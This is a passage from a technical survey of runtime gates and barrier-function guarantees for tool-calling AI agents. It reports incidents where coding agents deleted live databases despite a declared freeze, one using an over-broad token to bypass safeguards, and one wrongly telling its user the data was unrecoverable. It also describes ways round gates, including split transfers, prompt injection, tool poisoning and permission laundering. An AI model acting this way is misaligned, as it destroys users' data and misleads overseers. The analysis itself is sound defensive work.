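A rule's meaning depends on how the developer writes the effects. One of Ambar's examples is a rule against single transfers of more than 1,000 dollars. It tests whether a value called transferred_usd is at most 1,000. If each transfer overwrites this value with its own amount, ten transfers of 1,000 dollars all pass. If each transfer instead adds its amount to the value, the rule limits the total, and the kernel rejects the second transfer. The rule comes with advice to split a rejected transfer into smaller ones or request approval, but when transfers overwrite the value, splitting gets the whole sum through.

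### Budget, atomicity and rollback

According to T1, total spending never exceeds the budget. The kernel keeps the total in a counter with a lock, so two simultaneous calls can't both spend the last unit. In Ambar's simplest example, the budget is 10 dollars and each call costs 1 dollar, so the eleventh call raises an error. But the developer declares the cost per call, so the exact guarantee is about the number of calls. If the provider actually charges 3 dollars per call, the ten calls cost 30 dollars.

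The budget also limits how many actions an agent can take (T2). If each action uses at least 0.01 units of a 50-unit budget, the agent can take at most 5,000 actions.

*Atomicity* (T5) means that a rejected action leaves the budget and the table unchanged. It doesn't cover an approved action that fails halfway. If a tool crashes after copying 40 of 100 files, T5 doesn't ensure that the table shows 40.

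T7 concerns *rollback*, which means undoing an action. For actions the developer has marked as reversible, rollback restores the earlier table exactly. This is easy because the rollback function receives that table as an input. But rolling back an email lowers the counter without recalling the message. Suppose the limit is 100 emails and the developer has marked sending as reversible. An agent that sends 100 and rolls one back can then send another, so 101 emails go out while the counter is at 100. The developer can prevent this by marking sending as irreversible.

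Finally, T8 lets a developer designate emergency actions that can run even when the budget is empty. An agent that has used its last unit of budget to rent servers needs one, because doing nothing would leave the servers running. Such an action resembles the fallback in a safety filter, but T8 ensures only that an empty budget doesn't block it. The developer has to make sure it leads to a safe state.

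### What the labels cover

Ambar attaches one of four labels to each claim, which makes it easier to see how much support it has.

| Label | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Proven | Holds by construction, by induction over the code | Budget (T1), invariants (T3), total spending never falls (T4), atomicity (T5), a log that reveals tampering (T6), rollback (T7) |
| Conditional | Proven under stated assumptions | Termination (T2), emergency actions (T8) |
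| Empirical | Measured in tests | Results of test suites |
| Heuristic | Best effort, without a guarantee | An estimate of how close the state is to a limit; a barrier that looks several steps ahead |

In the project's own attack tests, ClampAI had a recall of 89.7%, which is an empirical result.

A second table in Ambar's documentation shows how the proven claims apply to different kinds of action:

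| Action | Budget | Invariants | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes only the table | Proven | Proven | Proven |
| Sends an email and adds 1 to a counter | Proven | Proven for the counter | Proven for the counter |
| Makes a web request or runs a shell command, with no declared effects | Proven | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Ambar states that the proofs cover only declared effects. If an action declares that it deletes one file and its code deletes 100, the kernel counts one. Another component compares the table with the real environment and halts the agent if they differ, but only after the files have been deleted.

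### A barrier on "risk"

ClampAI also offers a control barrier function, in a separate module that the eight claims don't mention. Ambar's example is

h = 1 − risk, with alpha = 0.1

where risk is a value in the table. Ambar describes alpha as controlling how fast h may decrease per step, but gives no formula in the documentation. If alpha plays the part of γ in the usual stepwise condition, h must keep at least nine tenths of its value in each step. At a risk of 0.20, h is 0.80 and must be at least 0.72 afterwards, so the risk may rise to 0.28. The gate would pass an action that raises it to 0.25 and block one that raises it to 0.30. If alpha is instead the largest absolute drop in h, the risk may rise to 0.30 in one step and reach 1 in eight.

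Under the usual condition, the risk can approach 1 but never reach it. If it starts at 0.20 and rises as fast as the condition allows, it reaches 0.72 after ten steps and 0.97 after thirty. A plain invariant that keeps the risk below 1 would also keep h positive. The barrier adds a limit on how fast the risk can rise, so the agent can't jump from 0.20 to 0.90 in one action, and a person watching the value has several steps to intervene.

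The barrier is only as reliable as the risk value it limits, and the example doesn't include a way to calculate that value. If the table has no entry for the change in risk, the code uses zero. If this entry is missing for all of an agent's actions, h therefore stays at 1 whatever the agent does.

A developer could assign each type of action a fixed change in risk. Suppose the risk starts at zero and each deletion adds 0.06. Under the usual condition, the gate allows seven deletions, which bring the risk to 0.42. It blocks the eighth because h is then 0.58 and may fall by at most 0.058. A cap of seven deletions would do the same and be easier to understand. The barrier is more useful when actions add different amounts of risk, since after seven deletions it would still allow an action that adds only 0.02. It also allows every action declared to lower the risk, so one wrong declaration of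 that kind can let additional dangerous actions through later.

A classifier or the language model could estimate the risk instead. The guarantee would then cover only the estimate, as with the text filters in the previous section, and nobody can check a risk of 0.25 with a measuring instrument.

### Trimming a proposal to fit the rules

Numerail, a prototype by a graduate student at the University of Arkansas at Little Rock, works with the numbers in the action itself instead of a single risk score. The agent submits its proposed action as a list of numbers, and an expert in the field writes the rules as numerical limits, which together define a convex region. If the list lies inside the region, Numerail executes it unchanged. Otherwise, Numerail looks for the nearest list inside the region and executes that, or executes nothing if none exists.

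The developer's example is an agent that runs an emergency room. One rule limits opioid doses to 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per hour, so Numerail would cut a proposed dose of 0.12 to 0.1. When a rule covers several numbers, the correction spreads over all of them. Suppose an agent proposes paying 700 euros on one invoice and 500 on another, but the total may not exceed 1,000. The nearest permitted payments are 600 and 400, which may settle neither invoice, whereas paying only the first would settle one. For many tool calls, it is therefore better to reject the proposal and let the agent try again.

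A separate program then checks the corrected list against every rule and blocks it if any rule fails. An error in the correction can prevent a useful action, but it can't let a forbidden one through. Only the checker has to be correct to guarantee this, and comparing numbers with limits is much simpler than finding the nearest permitted list. Su and colleagues divide the work the same way, with a language model proposing an equation and a model checker testing it.

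Numerail's projection resembles the CBF-QP, but most of its rules set fixed limits without restricting how fast the state may approach them. One exception lets a single decision reallocate at most 15% of current intensive-care capacity. If current capacity means the beds still available, this is the stepwise barrier condition with γ = 0.15. Each decision leaves at least 85% of the beds that were available before it, but ten in a row could leave about 20% of the original number. Another rule keeps at least two ventilators in reserve, however many decisions are made.

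*BiasMix-Finance* (2026) tests a similar design on investment advice. It checks portfolios that language models propose against limits on volatility, fees and concentration. In the first drafts, 67.2% of portfolios broke at least one limit. A convex program then moved each of these to the nearest permitted portfolio, after which none broke a limit. The program uses quadratic constraints because some limits, such as the one on volatility, involve squares and products of the fund weights. The benchmark has only 16 funds, and a correct projection must produce zero violations, so that result doesn't show that the corrected portfolios were good advice.

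### AIOSS and its claim of invariance

Jason Crowe's *A High-Assurance Execution Governor for Stochastic AI Agents* describes version 1.2 of AIOSS and claims more for it than the other two papers claim for their systems. AIOSS checks each proposed action against 67 constraints on physical limits, resources, the agent's authority and other properties of the system. To allow for sensor and rounding errors, it calculates with ranges instead of single numbers and requires each constraint to hold throughout the range.

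If a proposed action violates a constraint, AIOSS looks for the nearest permitted one. It measures nearness with a *Mahalanobis metric*, which weights the proposal's numbers by their importance and their noise. Some weighting is necessary when a proposal mixes units, because otherwise a change of three hospital beds would count as far larger than doubling a 0.1-milligram dose.

The space of actions is partly continuous, like an amount of money, and partly discrete, like the choice of a tool. The nearest action is hard to define for the discrete part. Suppose a file tool numbers its actions 1 for read, 2 for archive and 3 for delete. If a rule forbids deletion, the nearest permitted number is 2, so the gate archives the file. If the actions were numbered alphabetically, delete would be 2, and archiving and reading would be equally near. Archiving and reading both obey the rule, but the choice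 between them depends on an arbitrary numbering, not on what the agent was trying to do. Crowe assumes that the permitted set is *prox-regular*, which roughly means that any proposal close enough to the set has exactly one nearest point in it, but the proposal to delete isn't close enough to either alternative for this to help.

Crowe claims that AIOSS has a forward-invariant region, which the system can't leave under any sequence of permitted actions. The claim depends on assumptions about the constraints, numerical errors and computing time. AIOSS combines a control barrier function with a Lyapunov function, but Crowe's post specifies neither and provides no dynamics, proof, code or test results. For an agent that edits files and sends emails, the invariant region is only a design goal until someone defines the state and works out how each action changes it.

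AIOSS ranks its constraints by importance. If no action satisfies them all, it may relax the less important ones within set tolerances, but never the critical ones. This is the priority method from the section on conflicting rules, and it preserves the critical guarantees as long as the critical constraints can all be satisfied at once.

The most useful part of the design is a set of monitors that test the proof's assumptions while the system runs, such as how smoothly the constraint functions vary. If an assumption fails, AIOSS suspends its strongest guarantees and switches to a fallback action, so operators can see the proof's limits. However, Crowe claims only that the fallback is safe at that moment, not that the system will stay safe afterwards. That isn't enough for a car that can no longer stop in time, but it is enough for a system like a payment account, because the gate can always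 refuse the next payment.

### Counters that the gate keeps itself

All three designs can give exact guarantees for budgets, caps and counters if the gate itself keeps the number. Suppose a gate stores the total an agent has paid and enforces a limit of 1,000 euros. For each payment, it locks the total, adds the new amount and compares the sum with the limit. If the sum is within the limit, the gate saves the new total and only then sends the money. When the agent requests payments of 150 euros, six go through, and the gate rejects the seventh because the total would be 1,050. This guarantee requires no classifier or assumptions about the language model. If a payment fails after the gate has saved the total, the stored total is too high, which makes some of the budget unavailable but can't break the limit.

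In one of Ambar's examples, ClampAI runs as a server that approves or rejects other programs' actions, with a rule that allows at most 200 API calls. The requesting program supplies the current count, 5, along with an action that declares no effects. The server approves the action and returns a table in which the count is still 5. A program that keeps sending this request never reaches the limit, but it runs out of budget after 1,000 calls because the server tracks the budget itself and deducts 1 for each call.

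In another example, the gate reads the number of calls made that day from a database and is meant to allow at most 20. The wrapped function declares no effects, so unless the library adds one to the count itself, it tests the count as it stood before the call. When the count is 20, the rule still holds and the twenty-first call goes through. The developer can fix this by testing the count plus one. Even with the fix, two machines that read the database at the same moment may both get 19 and proceed, so reading the count and raising it must be a single locked operation.

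Ambar's ordinary lock works within one process, and a separate budget counter extends it to several processes on the same machine. The library has no shared budget for agents on different machines, so agents on two machines with budgets of $50 each can spend $100 in total.

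## Why does the proof break when actions are tool calls?

A spending counter maintained by the gate meets every premise of the stepwise proof, but most tool calls act on things the gate doesn't maintain, such as a bank's ledger, a colleague's inbox or a cloud provider's disks. Each premise can fail for these, as the example of a single bank account shows.

### A purchase that leads to an overdraft

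An agent pays from an account that holds 100 euros. A hotel has already reserved 80 euros, which the bank will deduct when the hotel finalizes the charge. The agent proposes a purchase of 50 euros.

Suppose the gate uses h = balance with γ = 1, so it only requires that the balance not fall below zero. The purchase takes h from 100 to 50, and the gate allows it. Then the hotel settles:

100 − 50 − 80 = −30

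The account is overdrawn, although every call that went through the gate satisfied the condition. A smaller γ would not have prevented this. With γ = 0.4, the gate would have blocked this purchase but allowed one of 40 euros, and the settlement would then have left the balance at −20 euros.

A balance of 50 euros with 80 pending obeys the rule, yet the next step breaks it whatever the agent does. It is a counterexample to induction, like the troublesome state of the circuit in the section on discrete time, and the remedy is again a stronger property:

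h = balance − pending charges

Now h is 20 before the purchase and would be −30 after it, so the gate blocks the call. It would allow a purchase of up to 20 euros. When the hotel settles, the balance and the pending charges both fall by 80, so h doesn't change. Permitted purchases keep h at zero or above and settlements don't change it, so the induction works. Pending charges can't be negative, so the balance stays at zero or above too. The 80 euros in pending charges correspond to v²/2 for the body in front of the wall. Each is the amount that will be lost even if the controller does its best from now on.

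The gate can't compute h if the tool that reads the account returns only the balance, without the pending charge. Even a listed charge may change, for instance if the guest uses the minibar and the hotel takes 95 euros instead of 80. If final bills never exceed the reserved amount by more than 20%, the gate can subtract 1.2 times the pending charge from the balance, which leaves 4 euros to spend. Without such a limit, it can't compute how much money is safe to spend.

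Halting the agent doesn't help once the purchase has gone through, because the hotel will still take its 80 euros. Doing nothing is safe here only while the balance covers the pending charges, whereas in ClampAI's table it was always safe because only the kernel could change the table. Baheri and Wei include a HALT action that hands control to a human, and they assume this ends the episode safely. In this example, that assumption is true when h is 20 and false when h is −30. A person who takes over may be able to cancel the booking or add money, but only before the settlement.

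### What the gate's record leaves out

Three numbers were enough to describe the car in the cruise control example, but a language-model agent has no such short description. Baheri and Wei point out that its natural state is the whole transcript of prompts, calls and replies so far, which can grow without limit. The contents of remote systems also matter, and the transcript includes only what the agent has read of them.

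A gate therefore works with an *abstraction*, a short list of facts that represents the real situation. The induction works only if the list and the proposed call together determine whether the next state is safe. If two situations produce the same list, the gate has to make the same decision in both.

Suppose an agent calls a tool to delete the storage volume "vol-7". If the gate's record contains only the volume's name, the gate can't distinguish a volume of test data from one that holds the only copy of a company's customer records. It has to treat both the same way, so it must either block a harmless clean-up or allow the customer records to be deleted. If the record also marked each volume as test or production, the gate could separate the two cases, as long as somebody kept the markings correct.

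Some of the missing facts concern the past. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a gate for calls that change orders, issue refunds or modify accounts. Whether such a call is permissible can depend on the database, earlier actions, what the agent has shown the user, prior authorisation, and whether someone has already attempted the operation. If the agent has already refunded 40 euros for a returned coat, repeating the call with the same arguments is a mistake, so the gate needs a record of the first refund.

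### Permitted calls that are harmful together

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a database and then emails an outside address. Each call may be routine, but together they can leak confidential data. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this *permission laundering*. An agent can read a confidential document, summarise it and send the summary out, with every call passing its own permission check.

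Payments can combine in the same way. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, note that one transfer of $4,800 is normal, whereas five in a row to the same destination suggest that someone is splitting a large sum to avoid attention. A gate that limits the total per destination to $10,000 would block the third transfer. But it would miss five transfers to five accounts that belong to the same person, because it doesn't record who owns each account.

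Kaptein and colleagues make the *execution path*, the sequence of steps so far, part of what the gate evaluates. Each of their policies is a function

π(A, P, s, Σ)

where A is the agent, P its path, s the proposed action, and Σ a record shared by all agents in the organisation. The result is the probability that the action would violate the policy. One policy gives every piece of data a sensitivity level and remembers the highest level the agent has touched. If that level is 3 on a scale up to 4, an external email gets a score of 0.75. The same email gets a score of 0 if the agent has read only public data.

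For the policies that Kaptein and colleagues list, the gate needs only a few running values, such as the highest sensitivity so far, the number of steps, and whether a human has approved an external action, so it doesn't have to reread the whole path each time. These values are a state in the control engineer's sense, but they can be too coarse. One policy blocks external actions by high-risk agents unless an approval appears somewhere in the path, so as written, an approval for one email also allows every later one in the same task.

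The shared record Σ is needed to address harm that involves several agents. In a bank, one agent may advise on a confidential merger while another trades shares. If the first delegates a task to the second, confidential information can pass between their departments even though each agent stays within its own permissions. Kaptein and colleagues present their framework as a concept, without experiments.

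A few systems enforce rules about sequences. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes one that rejects a call if the specification requires authentication first and none has taken place. Jiang and colleagues attach to each piece of data a list of the destinations it may reach. When a tool combines several pieces, the result may go only where all of them may go. A summary that combines a public web page with a confidential contract can therefore go only where the contract may go. Since this list can shrink but never grow, it is an inductive invariant. Jiang and colleagues limit their claim to data that visibly passes through their gate and to tools whose descriptions are trustworthy.

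*Unsafe Only in Combination*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses the word "barrier" for a defence against such combinations. Its main example combines text from an untrusted source, access to private data, and a tool that sends information out. Each may be useful and harmless alone, but together they let an attacker steal the data. The defence represents each dangerous combination as a *hyperedge*, a link that can join more than two items, and gives it a weight. When a proposed call would complete one, the defence looks for the smallest change that removes the danger. Across three sets of tests, it reduced the share of successful attacks from 27.03% to 1.18%.

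Like the CBF-QP, this defence makes the smallest change that satisfies a safety constraint. But a hyperedge only marks certain capabilities as dangerous in combination, and doesn't limit how quickly an agent approaches a boundary. The evidence for the defence is a measured success rate rather than a proof from known dynamics. Some attacks still succeeded, so the defence did not make the benchmark's set of safe outcomes invariant.

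A person or program must also identify which combinations of tools are dangerous. Thirty tools form 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, not counting differences in order or arguments.

### Effects that differ from the declaration

ClampAI's proofs cover only declared effects, and a declaration can be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. If an agent that is allowed to send 100 emails a day writes to a mailing list with 2,000 members, its email counter rises by 1 but 2,000 people receive the message. A tool that deletes one customer record may also delete that customer's orders and invoices if the database's designer linked them.

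The gate's developer often hasn't written the tools. Many agents find theirs through the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to external services. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, cites a study that found tool poisoning, an attack that works through a tool's own description, in 5.5% of 1,899 open-source MCP servers. A gate that takes a tool's declared effects from a poisoned description relies on false information about what the tool does.

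Sometimes the effect is unknown even after the call. Suppose an account holds 100 euros and a request to pay 60 receives no answer. The money may or may not have left the account, so an agent that tries again may leave the balance at −20 euros. The methods for uncertain models still work here because there are only two possibilities. The gate can treat the payment as completed, record a balance of 40 euros and block the second attempt. Assuming the worst requires a complete list of possible effects, which is available for a payment but not for a shell command that runs a program the agent has just written.

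### The nearest safe call

Replacing an unsafe call with the nearest safe one can work if the part to change is a quantity, as with Numerail's doses and payments. But there is no natural distance between deleting a file and sending an email. A developer can assign penalties to replacements, but the "nearest" call then depends on those penalties, as it depended on the arbitrary numbering of file operations in the AIOSS example. *LEANGUARD* therefore lets the language model correct a blocked call using feedback from the gate, or lets the gate repair the call and prove that the repaired call complies. The proofs use Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks mathematical arguments.

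Without a distance between calls, a gate is less helpful but no less safe, because the proof doesn't need the nearest permitted input. The proof does need at least one safe call in every state, and refusing everything isn't always safe, as the pending hotel charge shows.

### A barrier with only two values

Many rules for agents have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether an outsider can open a confidential file. With the two-valued h of ClampAI's proof, 0 for safe and −1 for unsafe, the stepwise condition is

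h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) × 0 = 0

for every γ. It requires only that the next state be safe, so the designer can't use γ to make the agent more careful near the boundary. If the gate's prediction is slightly wrong, there is also no margin to absorb the error. The car on an unexpected slope came 18 centimetres too close, whereas a file is either public or it isn't.

A count can sometimes serve as a distance. Suppose a company has three copies of its data and must keep at least one, so h = copies − 1 starts at 2. With γ = 0.5, an agent may delete one copy, which takes h to 1. It may not delete another, because h would fall to 0 and must now stay at or above 0.5. The gate therefore keeps one copy more than the minimum, which gives people time to notice that the number has fallen. But this works only if each deletion removes one copy. If the original and both backups are on the same volume, deleting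 that volume takes h from 2 to −1 in a single call.

Marín and Chaudhary propose a score between −1 and 1 for the agent's overall condition, based on statistics such as changes in its pattern of calls. Their system extends the recent trend to estimate when the score will cross zero. If the score fell from 0.6 to 0.5 over the last ten operations, the system would predict that it will reach zero after another fifty. This forecast can warn of gradual drift if the score measures the right thing, but it can't warn of a single ordinary-looking call that deletes a database. Marín and Chaudhary leave measuring how well the system performs to future work.

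### Changes that never reach the gate

The induction doesn't cover changes that bypass the gate, but other people and programs also edit files, move money and grant permissions. Suppose an agent schedules a job that will empty a folder at two in the morning. The gate approves the job in the afternoon, when the folder contains only temporary files. At midnight a colleague saves a report there, and at two the job deletes the report.

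Security researchers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem, in which a program acts on the result of a check after the thing it checked has changed. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) studies the problem in language-model agents, using a benchmark of 66 realistic user tasks. Combining prompt rewriting, monitoring for changes in the checked data, and tool fusing reduced the vulnerabilities in the runs from 12% to 8%. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* cites work that found the problem in ten open-source browser agents, where a web page can change between an agent's plan and its click.

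The margins that protect a robot between measurements rely on its top speed, which limits how far it can move in that time, but nothing similar limits how much a database entry can change. If all the data are in one database, the gate can lock them while it checks and acts, but it can't lock another company's website or a colleague's inbox.

The agent itself may also bypass the gate. If it can run code, it may write a script that contacts a service directly, without using the tool that the gate monitors. Kaptein and colleagues therefore call interception "an architectural assumption, not a proven invariant".

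### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze, during which the agent was not to change anything. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent still deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

The proof requires a controller that applies only permitted inputs, and that premise failed completely here. According to SaaStr, Lemkin's company, the agent's instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters, but the platform had no way to enforce a freeze. The rule existed only as text for the model to read, so nothing could block a forbidden command. The app's development and live versions also shared a database, so even a gate that allowed deletions only in the "development" database would have had a wrong record of the state.

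Lemkin restored the data, although the agent had told him they couldn't be recovered and the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) lists the loss as permanent. Replit then began giving each app separate development and live databases and restricting the agent to the development one by default. Unlike the warnings, that restriction doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

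In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live data of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was trying to fix a mismatch between login credentials and deleted a storage volume that held the data (Jacobs, *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*). According to the model's explanation, which the company's founder published, it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused that behaviour.

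In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the cloud provider Railway's own description of the incident, Abdelwahab writes that the agent found an access token on the user's machine. The token was valid for the whole account, far more than the task required. The agent used it to send a delete command directly to Railway's API, bypassing the safeguards in Railway's other tools.

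The declared effect would have been wrong too. A user who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the same deletion through the API took effect immediately and made the backups appear unavailable. A gate whose developer had learned the effect of "delete volume" from the website would have predicted a recoverable change. Railway later recovered the data and added the 48-hour delay to its API. The delay makes the gate's task easier because a mistaken deletion can now be undone during that time.

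### Text as a disturbance

Engineers can allow for a slope because they know how steep roads get. An agent's main disturbance is the text its tools return, such as web pages, emails and support tickets. An attacker can hide instructions in this text, which is called *prompt injection*. One sentence may change the agent's next call from a search to a deletion, and nobody has a way to measure text that would let engineers bound that change.

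Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says that language models don't inherently distinguish instructions from data. It compares a model to a "confusable deputy", a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges can trick into misusing its access. Programmers can completely prevent SQL injection, in which hostile data ends up in a database command. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* quotes the agency's warning that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the same way.

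But an unlimited disturbance to the model doesn't necessarily break the proof. As with robots that take orders from a language model, the text the model reads affects only the action it proposes. A gate that caps refunds at 50 euros per order will block a refund of 500 euros, whatever the customer's message contains.

The proof fails when hostile text reaches the gate's inputs. Suppose refunds above 50 euros need a manager's approval, and a language model decides from the support ticket whether the manager has given it. An attacker can write "approved by the manager" in the ticket. If the gate instead reads the approval from a database that only managers can change, the attacker's sentence has no effect. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) lists fallible judgements like the language model's among the ways agents strain the classical theory of program monitors.

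A designer who can't limit the text can still bound the harm from the calls by assuming that the agent will always propose the most harmful call the gate permits. This worst case is a known sum of money for a refund tool with a cap, but it is almost anything for a tool that runs any command on an internet-connected computer.

### A narrow interface as the remedy

A defender of the method can reply that most of these failures come from giving agents broad tools. Nearly all the premises could hold again for a gate if the agent had only a few tools, their effects were described completely and correctly, and there was no other route to the same systems. Business software often comes close to this. For example, a customer service agent may need only ten operations on one database, which can enforce the locks itself.

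Such gates don't have to make an agent less useful. *Reason Less, Verify More* reports that small checks on a call's arguments and the database raised the share of benchmark tasks that agents completed. An agent that breaks a policy without noticing can leave the database in a state that makes the task impossible to finish, and the checks prevent this.

Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, provide a more demanding test. Their agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, runs experiments on single charged atoms that electric fields hold in a trap. It writes its own programs for ARTIQ, the laboratory's control system, so the set of possible actions is enormous. But the gate judges each program only by what it would make the hardware do:

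1. A syntax check looks for known dangerous constructs, such as commands that start other programs on the host computer.
2. A simulator runs the program and records every operation it would send to the hardware.
3. The gate compares each frequency, amplitude, voltage and pulse with the limits that a human operator has set for that device.
4. If all values are within their limits, the gate issues a token. The token is valid for a single call with exactly these contents, and no call reaches the hardware without one.

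Actions that could cause irreversible damage need a token from a human. The agent has no connection to the oven that supplies the atoms.

Wang and colleagues tested the system with 1,932 programs, many of which were designed to get past the gate. The gate rejected every operation that exceeded a limit in the simulator, including operations whose values built up over loops. It also approved all 631 realistic calibration programs in the set. If future programs resemble these, the false rejection rate could still be up to about 0.5%, at 95% confidence. The table compares the system with the premises of the proof.

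| Premise | How the laboratory meets it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| State | Each declared device has known settings | Values left over from an earlier program |
| Dynamics | The simulator works out each program's operations | It doesn't reproduce some features of the device drivers |
| Input | Settings are numbers, and the gate can refuse a program | The gate offers no corrected program |
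| Barrier | The operator sets a limit for each device | Missing or wrong limits |
| No bypass | The agent reaches the hardware only with a token | A file scan can run the agent's code before the review |
| Disturbance | No language model takes part in the decision | Disguised code can pass the syntax check |

The remaining gap in the state allows harmful combinations of values that were approved separately. Wang and colleagues argue that a value left over from an earlier program is acceptable because the gate or an operator has already approved it. Suppose, however, that two channels feed the same laser beam, whose total power must stay below 100 units. One program leaves the first channel at 60, and a later program sets the second to 60. If the gate checks only the values in the current program, it can approve both, and the total reaches 120. To prevent this, the gate would have to track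 the current settings and check their sum.

Devices that the operator hasn't declared are another weak point. Wang and colleagues write that the gate blocks programs that use such devices and refers them to a human, but their list of the gate's limitations includes undeclared channels that pass. The gate also stores its approvals, so if the operator later tightens a limit, a program approved earlier can still run under the looser one until the operator cancels its approval.

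When a program measures an atom and uses the result to decide what to do next, the simulator checks only the branch in which the detector counts no light. Twenty measurements with two outcomes each would create about a million branches. The gate's guarantee therefore covers only programs whose operations don't depend on measurements, and the syntax check is meant to reject the others. This restriction didn't prevent the calibrations in the study, but it rules out experiments that must react to measurements within nanoseconds.

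The reply holds up well within these limits because the laboratory can list its devices, each has a safe range, and the gate can calculate most effects before they happen. The guarantee is only that no program pushes a declared device beyond its set limit, so a program can obey every limit and still run a meaningless experiment. An office assistant with a browser, an inbox and a shell has no comparable list of devices and ranges, so its developers would have to remove or restrict those tools before they could make even this guarantee.

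The file scan is the most direct threat to the laboratory's guarantee, because it can run the agent's code before any check takes place. Wang and colleagues plan to close this gap later, but have left it open to avoid slowing the agent down.

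## What can be guaranteed for agents that act by tool calls?

A gate can guarantee that an agent never breaks a rule if every violation happens at a definite step and the gate has reliable facts to recognise that step before it happens. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Shawn Ray proves that a gate cannot enforce any other rules exactly. When the facts are uncertain, the best available guarantee is a limit on the probability of harm.

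### Rules that a gate can enforce exactly

The proof extends older work on programs that monitor other programs. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that follow a program's steps and stop it before a forbidden one. Such a monitor can enforce only *safety properties*, which are rules of the form "nothing bad ever happens". Every violation of such a rule shows after finitely many steps, and no later step can repair it. For example, a rule might forbid a program from sending messages after it has read a file. To enforce this rule, the monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file.

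Ray applies this to gates that allow, block or replace a tool call before it runs. The gate must be *sound*, meaning the executed calls never break the rule, whatever the agent proposes. It must also be *transparent*, meaning it never interferes with a series of proposals that obeys the rule. Without the transparency requirement, a gate that blocks everything would count as a success. A gate can be both sound and transparent exactly when the rule is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to tell whether the calls so far obey it. The gate may also look up outside facts, as long as the answers are always right.

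Ray's main example is an assistant that sends emails and transfers money. One rule caps the total transferred to each recipient per day. The gate enforces it with a spending counter, as in the earlier payment example, but keeps a separate counter for each recipient and day. With a cap of 1,000 euros, the assistant can send Anna 600 euros and then 300. The gate then blocks a further 200 euros to Anna but allows 200 to Ben. Each day has its own counters, so the gate never needs to reset one. It does need a trusted clock, because an agent that could change the date could get a new counter at any time.

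With h equal to the unspent part of the cap, this is the stepwise barrier condition with γ = 1.

Analysing a rule can be much harder than enforcing it. A company with hundreds of rules might want to know whether a given rule can ever block anything, since one that can't probably contains a mistake. Ray proves that no program can answer this for every rule that uses two counters, if the counters can go up and down and the rule can test them for zero. Two such counters are enough to simulate any computer program, so answering the question for every such rule would also settle whether any given program halts, which is undecidable. A program can answer the question for the transfer cap, because its counters only go up and the gate compares them only with a fixed limit, which makes all values above the limit equivalent. Each recipient also has separate counters, so it's enough to analyse one recipient.

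*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* describes a gate that rejects every tool call that breaks a rule, such as a rule requiring authentication before access. On retail and airline tasks, the gate raised compliance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Perfect compliance was expected from this design, so the increase in task success is more informative. Success rates rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5.

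### Rules about what must eventually happen

No gate of this kind can enforce the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". A payment still unconfirmed after a year could be confirmed tomorrow, so no finite record breaks the rule. If the gate blocks a proposed payment, it may be interfering with an agent that would have confirmed it. If the gate allows the payment, the agent may never confirm it, and the gate can't reverse it.

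*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) describes monitors that can hold back actions and release them later. Such a monitor can enforce a rule that every payment must have a confirmation by holding the payment until the agent sends the confirmation. This works only if the payment can wait. If the agent needs the bank's receipt number to write the confirmation, it can never send the confirmation, because the bank won't issue the number until the payment goes through.

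Adding a deadline to a requirement gives it a definite moment of violation. In Schneider's example of access to a shared resource, "nobody waits forever" is not a safety property, but "nobody waits longer than a set time" is. "Every payment is confirmed within 24 hours" is also a safety property, but a gate still can't enforce it by blocking calls, because it can't stop time from passing or make the agent send a confirmation. A designer can instead forbid new payments while an earlier one is unconfirmed. This leaves at most one payment unconfirmed, but it delays an agent that would have confirmed several together.

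*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a *shield*, the reinforcement learning term for a component that checks each proposed action against a formal rule and blocks violations. The shield stops an agent from declaring its task finished while it still has a duty to fulfil. In the paper's example, an agent must check the distance before booking a trip, may not book a flight of less than 500 kilometres, and must eventually book something. The shield treats the rest of the task as a game between the agent and its surroundings. It blocks calls after which the agent could no longer be sure of obeying the rules, and it suggests calls that make progress. The agent can't finish without a successful booking, but it may keep making useless calls.

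One language model translates the written manual into MENTOR's formal rules, and another interprets the task and the tools' replies. Anand and colleagues test the translation on examples but acknowledge that this doesn't prove the rules match the manual.

### When a fallible judge supplies the facts

Another rule for Ray's assistant forbids emailing personal information to anyone not on an approved list. The gate can check recipients against the list exactly, but it needs a *judge*, such as a language model, to decide whether an email contains personal information. The judge gives each proposed call a risk score, and the gate blocks calls that score at or above a threshold. A lower threshold lets fewer violations through but blocks more harmless calls.

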